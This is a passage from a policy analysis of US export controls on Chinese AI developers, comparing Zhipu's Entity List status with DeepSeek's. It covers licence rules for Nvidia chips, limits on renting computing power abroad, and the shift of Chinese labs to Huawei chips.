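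But the truce may not explain everything. In Associated Press' *Bessent blames Lutnick's U.S. Commerce Department for not restricting Nvidia chips* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 November that the Treasury, State and Defense departments and the US Trade Representative had wanted Megaspeed listed for months, and that Commerce "has the pen". Treasury, State and Defense make up a majority of the committee when the Treasury takes part, so a lack of votes was probably not the obstacle.

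Bessent's position matters because he has led the trade talks with China, so he would have had more reason than most to oppose listing a suspected chip smuggler if it had seemed likely to end the truce. He was also not pressing for tighter controls across the board. A week later he said that sales of older Nvidia chips to China needed no further restrictions, according to Associated Press' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

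Commerce listed Megaspeed ten days after Bessent's complaint. During those ten days, its secretary, Howard Lutnick, was under scrutiny for his reportedly close relationship with Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal prominently involving Megaspeed. The New York Times had reported that Lutnick resisted tighter limits on sales of Nvidia's more advanced chips to China. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026), former officials described "chaos" and micromanagement at the department and alleged that it had failed to act on evidence of smuggling. There are other signs of trouble at the department. BIS said in early 2025 that it would replace a Biden-era rule on worldwide access to AI chips, but had not done so by June 2026. When it issued the remote-access rule that November, BIS (2026) stated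 that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

Kessler may have been protecting the truce while the department was also slow and badly run, and the public evidence does not show how much each has kept DeepSeek off the list. Neither explanation involves a finding that DeepSeek poses less risk than Zhipu. The Biden administration published Zhipu's listing five days before it left office, when there was no truce to protect. DeepSeek became famous that same month, and its listing was still unpublished when the truce began. On the available evidence, timing explains the companies' different treatment better than their conduct does.

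## What a listing changes in practice

Zhipu has been on the Entity List for almost two years and DeepSeek has not, so comparing them gives a rough test of what a listing does. Sceptics of listing AI labs argue both that it is only symbolic and that it does harm by driving labs to Huawei.

A listing could be called symbolic because country-wide controls already keep Nvidia's best AI chips from every Chinese lab. Since 19 November 2026, another rule has limited how much computing power foreign data centres can rent to Chinese companies, listed or not. A listing also wouldn't stop distillation. If these are the only considerations, adding DeepSeek would annoy Beijing and have almost no effect on DeepSeek.

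People who think listings do harm worry that a lab with no hope of buying American chips will help improve Huawei's. Nvidia's lead rests partly on software, because most AI researchers write for its programming system, CUDA, and adapting a model to Huawei's Ascend chips takes skilled engineers considerable time. A lab that has to do this work also finds faults in Huawei's tools, and fixing them makes Ascend easier for the next customer to use. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of accounts of Shanghai's annual AI conference for the Asia Society, an American think tank, describes critics who fear that successful workarounds will become permanent, even if Washington later revises its controls.

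These arguments conflict, since a listing that changes nothing cannot push anyone towards Huawei. Judging between them requires knowing what a lab loses by being listed.

### The same purchases for Zhipu and DeepSeek

Suppose both companies went looking for American technology in December 2026.

| What the lab wants | Zhipu (listed) | DeepSeek (not listed) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's B300, a top chip, sent to China | Near-certain refusal | Near-certain refusal |
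| Nvidia's H200, sent from the US to China | Near-certain refusal | BIS decides case by case |
| Ordinary American servers or software | Licence needed, usually refused | Usually no licence needed |
| A lot of rented computing power in Malaysia | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| A little rented computing power in Malaysia | Legally risky for the supplier | Generally allowed |

The sceptics are right that the listing makes no difference for the B300. It matters most for the H200, an older chip that is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January and replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. To qualify, a chip must have a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second and a total processing performance (TPP) below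 21,000. TPP, the government's measure of computing speed, is roughly the trillions of operations a chip performs each second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works with. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the policy's many conditions. The chips must ship from the United States after an independent American laboratory has tested them. A product's total shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers, measured in total processing performance. The exporter must also certify that the chips are not intended for anyone on the Entity List and that no listed party will get remote access to them. Zhipu is listed, so it cannot buy H200s under this policy or rent time on those that a Chinese cloud company buys under it. DeepSeek may be able to do both because it is not listed.

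DeepSeek may still not get H200s even if it isn't listed. The exporter must give the same assurance about military users, and BIS could turn DeepSeek down based on the State Department official's accusations. The Chinese government also has a say, and Reuters reported in January 2026 that it had given DeepSeek conditional approval to buy the chips. While a listing lasted, neither government's approval would matter, because no exporter could truthfully sign the certificate.

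The legal difference is just as sharp for ordinary servers and software, but it probably matters less. DeepSeek can buy most of them freely, although a separate rule requires a licence for some items if the seller knows they are for the Chinese military. Zhipu cannot buy them freely, but Chinese companies also make servers and business software. Losing American suppliers adds inconvenience and expense but is unlikely to determine whether a lab can train a good model.

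A listing therefore matters most when the US relaxes its controls on China as a whole. Without the January policy, the H200 row would look like the B300 row. If the US later allows exports of newer chips on similar terms, listed labs will miss out on those too, without further action by BIS.

### Rented chips abroad

Until November, the easiest way for a Chinese lab to use Nvidia's best chips was to use ones located in another country. Graylin and colleagues found that China's most advanced models were still trained largely on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which labs accessed through partners abroad. BIS had traditionally treated renting out computing power as a service, not an export, so the rules on shipping chips to China did not cover rented computing power well.

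The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of this gap. Its main provision, 15 CFR 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. DeepSeek therefore could not avoid the rule by renting through a Singapore subsidiary.

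"Significant" means more than 12 million units of TPP in total, equal to about 750 H100s according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). One H100 scores about 15,800. A Blackwell chip such as the B200 scores about 36,000, so a customer using B200s reaches the limit at about 330 chips.

That is enough for research but not for much more. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours to train, which would take about five months on 750 H800s, which score the same as H100s. Labs now train much larger models. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to the total across data centres networked to work as one, so a lab can't avoid it by splitting the work among them. A lab could still rent from several unconnected sites, but training one large model that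 way would be very hard.

Data centres that already provided this much computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see next. A second restriction applies in the Malaysian example. Sending advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence unless the recipient is a company headquartered in the United States.

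All this applies equally to Zhipu and DeepSeek. Below the limit, however, DeepSeek can generally rent a few hundred chips, while a supplier that knowingly equips a data centre for Zhipu risks breaching the Entity List rules.

Foreign governments can make a listing more restrictive than US law alone does. The day after Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other firms, Malaysia advised its data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). But Commerce had listed those seven over the risk of chip diversion, and Malaysia might not treat a model developer in Beijing the same way.

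### Zhipu's business and models since January 2025

Zhipu has grown enormously since it was added to the Entity List. Its revenue in 2024, the last full year before the listing, was about 312 million yuan ($43 million), according to its Hong Kong prospectus. By July 2026 its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current subscriptions and contracts, was on course for $1 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in a Bloomberg report, which is summarised in 凤凰网's *消息称智谱建成大型AI数据中心* (2026). Its shares, sold to investors at HK$116.20 in January 2026, reached HK$2,980 on 22 June, which valued the company at more than HK$1 trillion, or about $128 billion.

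Zhipu's growth doesn't show that the listing did no harm, because the company might have grown faster without it and a listing does not restrict sales of its shares or models. Comparing Zhipu with its rival Moonshot is more useful. Moonshot was not on the list, but within days of releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, it had to stop taking new subscribers because it was short of computing power.

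Zhipu responded to its own shortage by building a data centre. In July Bloomberg reported that the company had finished the one-gigawatt site, which is equipped only with Chinese chips, and had switched on part of it. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) called it one of the largest sites built by any Chinese model developer. *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre* (Chang, 2026) reported that Zhipu's shares, which had been falling, rose 37 per cent on the news.

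Bloomberg's source said that Zhipu had built or was running several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. A cluster of 10,000 Huawei chips probably draws 10 to 20 megawatts, so several of that size would use only a small part of the site's gigawatt capacity. Zhipu's computing power depends on how quickly it can fill the rest, and therefore on how many chips Chinese factories can make.

It is also unclear how much of its training Zhipu has moved to Chinese chips. Training a model takes far more computing power in one place than serving it (running the finished model for customers), and many labs that serve models on Chinese chips still train on Nvidia's. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, a fairly small image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. When it launched the much larger GLM-5 a month later, it said it was using chips from Huawei and other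 Chinese companies to serve the model.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* later went further, reporting that Zhipu claims to have trained the whole GLM-5 family on about 100,000 Ascend 910B chips, with no Nvidia chips at any stage. That would include GLM-5.2, which in June 2026 ranked above every other openly available model on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing firm. If the claim is right, it is the best evidence that a listed lab can build a strong model without American chips, but Zhipu has good commercial reasons to make it. Paul Triolo, who wrote about hardware for the Asia Society, said only that Zhipu had trained "a version of" GLM-5.2 on Ascend. A lab could do that even if it had developed the original on other chips.

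The delay of Zhipu's next model casts more doubt on the idea that the company no longer depends on American chips. Two people told Reuters that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026 and missed the date (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). One of them blamed the delay partly on American labs' improved safeguards against distillation, and said the remote-access rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect on 19 November, so it can hardly explain why the model was already late.

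If a limit on American chips abroad can delay GLM-5.5, Zhipu was probably counting on some of those chips, 22 months after a listing that should have made them harder to get. Another possible explanation is that Zhipu may soon face more competition for the domestic chips it uses. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot rents chips abroad and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Zhipu did not immediately reply to Reuters. On 23 November it released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, and said a new design let it match models three or four times its size.

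Reuters' sources did not blame the Entity List for any of this, and they described similar problems at labs that are not on it. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad, and it has cancelled a $150 million deal to use Blackwell chips in Indonesia. DeepSeek's researchers estimated in October that they were three to six months behind the best American models and could fall nine months behind if they could no longer distil at all, The News International reported. The measures that seem to be slowing Chinese labs most apply to all of them.

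### Who moved to Huawei, and why

DeepSeek also turned to Huawei without being on the Entity List, which weakens the case that the listing pushed Zhipu there. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to use Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1. DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor on Ascend, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training, keeping Ascend for serving. Huawei has since claimed that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend chips handled post-training for DeepSeek's V4, according to Tom's Hardware. Post-training refines a model after its initial training and usually takes much less computing power.

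Chinese policy also encouraged labs to use domestic chips. In late 2025 Beijing told new data centres that had received state money to use only Chinese AI chips. A lab in China would therefore have had strong reasons to prepare for Huawei's Ascend chips even if Commerce had never listed any AI developers.

iFlytek, on the list since October 2019, offers a longer record. It did not immediately give up Nvidia. The Financial Times reported in March 2023 that iFlytek had been renting access to Nvidia's A100, by then a restricted chip. That October it announced a large Ascend cluster built with Huawei, and it says it has since trained its Spark language models on Chinese chips. The switch came four years after the listing but only a year after the US restricted advanced chips for the whole of China, which suggests that the country-wide controls did more to bring it about.

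The listing probably had some effect on iFlytek's choice, though. In 2023, unlisted Chinese labs could still legally buy Nvidia's H800, but iFlytek could not. The listing mattered because the general controls allowed sales of that chip, as they do with the H200 today.

DeepSeek would face a similar choice if Commerce listed it. Triolo expects Moonshot and Alibaba to keep their most important training on Nvidia chips for as long as they can get them, and to switch only when Huawei's Ascend chips prove reliable or relying on Nvidia becomes too risky. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia fits that pattern. A listing would therefore give DeepSeek another reason to commit to Huawei, as critics argue, but it would add only modestly to the pressure DeepSeek is already under. Huawei would also gain less than the critics fear as long as it cannot make enough chips for its existing customers.

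Developers that move to Huawei's Ascend chips still give up performance. People in the industry told Alvin Wang Graylin and colleagues that Huawei's chips were about two generations behind the leading ones, and one described them as "less than H100". The Ascend 910C runs finished models at roughly 60 per cent of the H100's speed, according to a Council on Foreign Relations report cited by Tom's Hardware, and the best American chips could be more than 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027. Huawei tries to compensate by linking up to 8,192 chips into one system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD. Graylin thinks this is a costly but workable way to train models, but much less effective at making them cheaper to run.

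Adapting models to domestic chips also takes Chinese labs' engineers away from improving the models. Supporters of the controls reply that this is the intended effect. Graylin concludes that the controls place a measurable burden on Chinese labs and that the labs are not fully evading them in frontier development, but that further tightening will achieve less now that the labs have organised their work around the chip shortage.

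The request Graylin heard most often in Shanghai was for removal from American sanctions, export-control and risk lists, which suggests that listings matter to Chinese companies. The people he spoke to presented removal as a small concession for Washington that would be highly symbolic for Beijing. He favours trying it, with conditions, for a few companies whose work is not sensitive. He also reports the sceptics' objection that delisting gives Chinese companies real capability in return for goodwill. For Zhipu, that would mean a chance to buy H200s and unrestricted access to ordinary American goods, though it might not buy many of either because it has built a data centre for Chinese chips.
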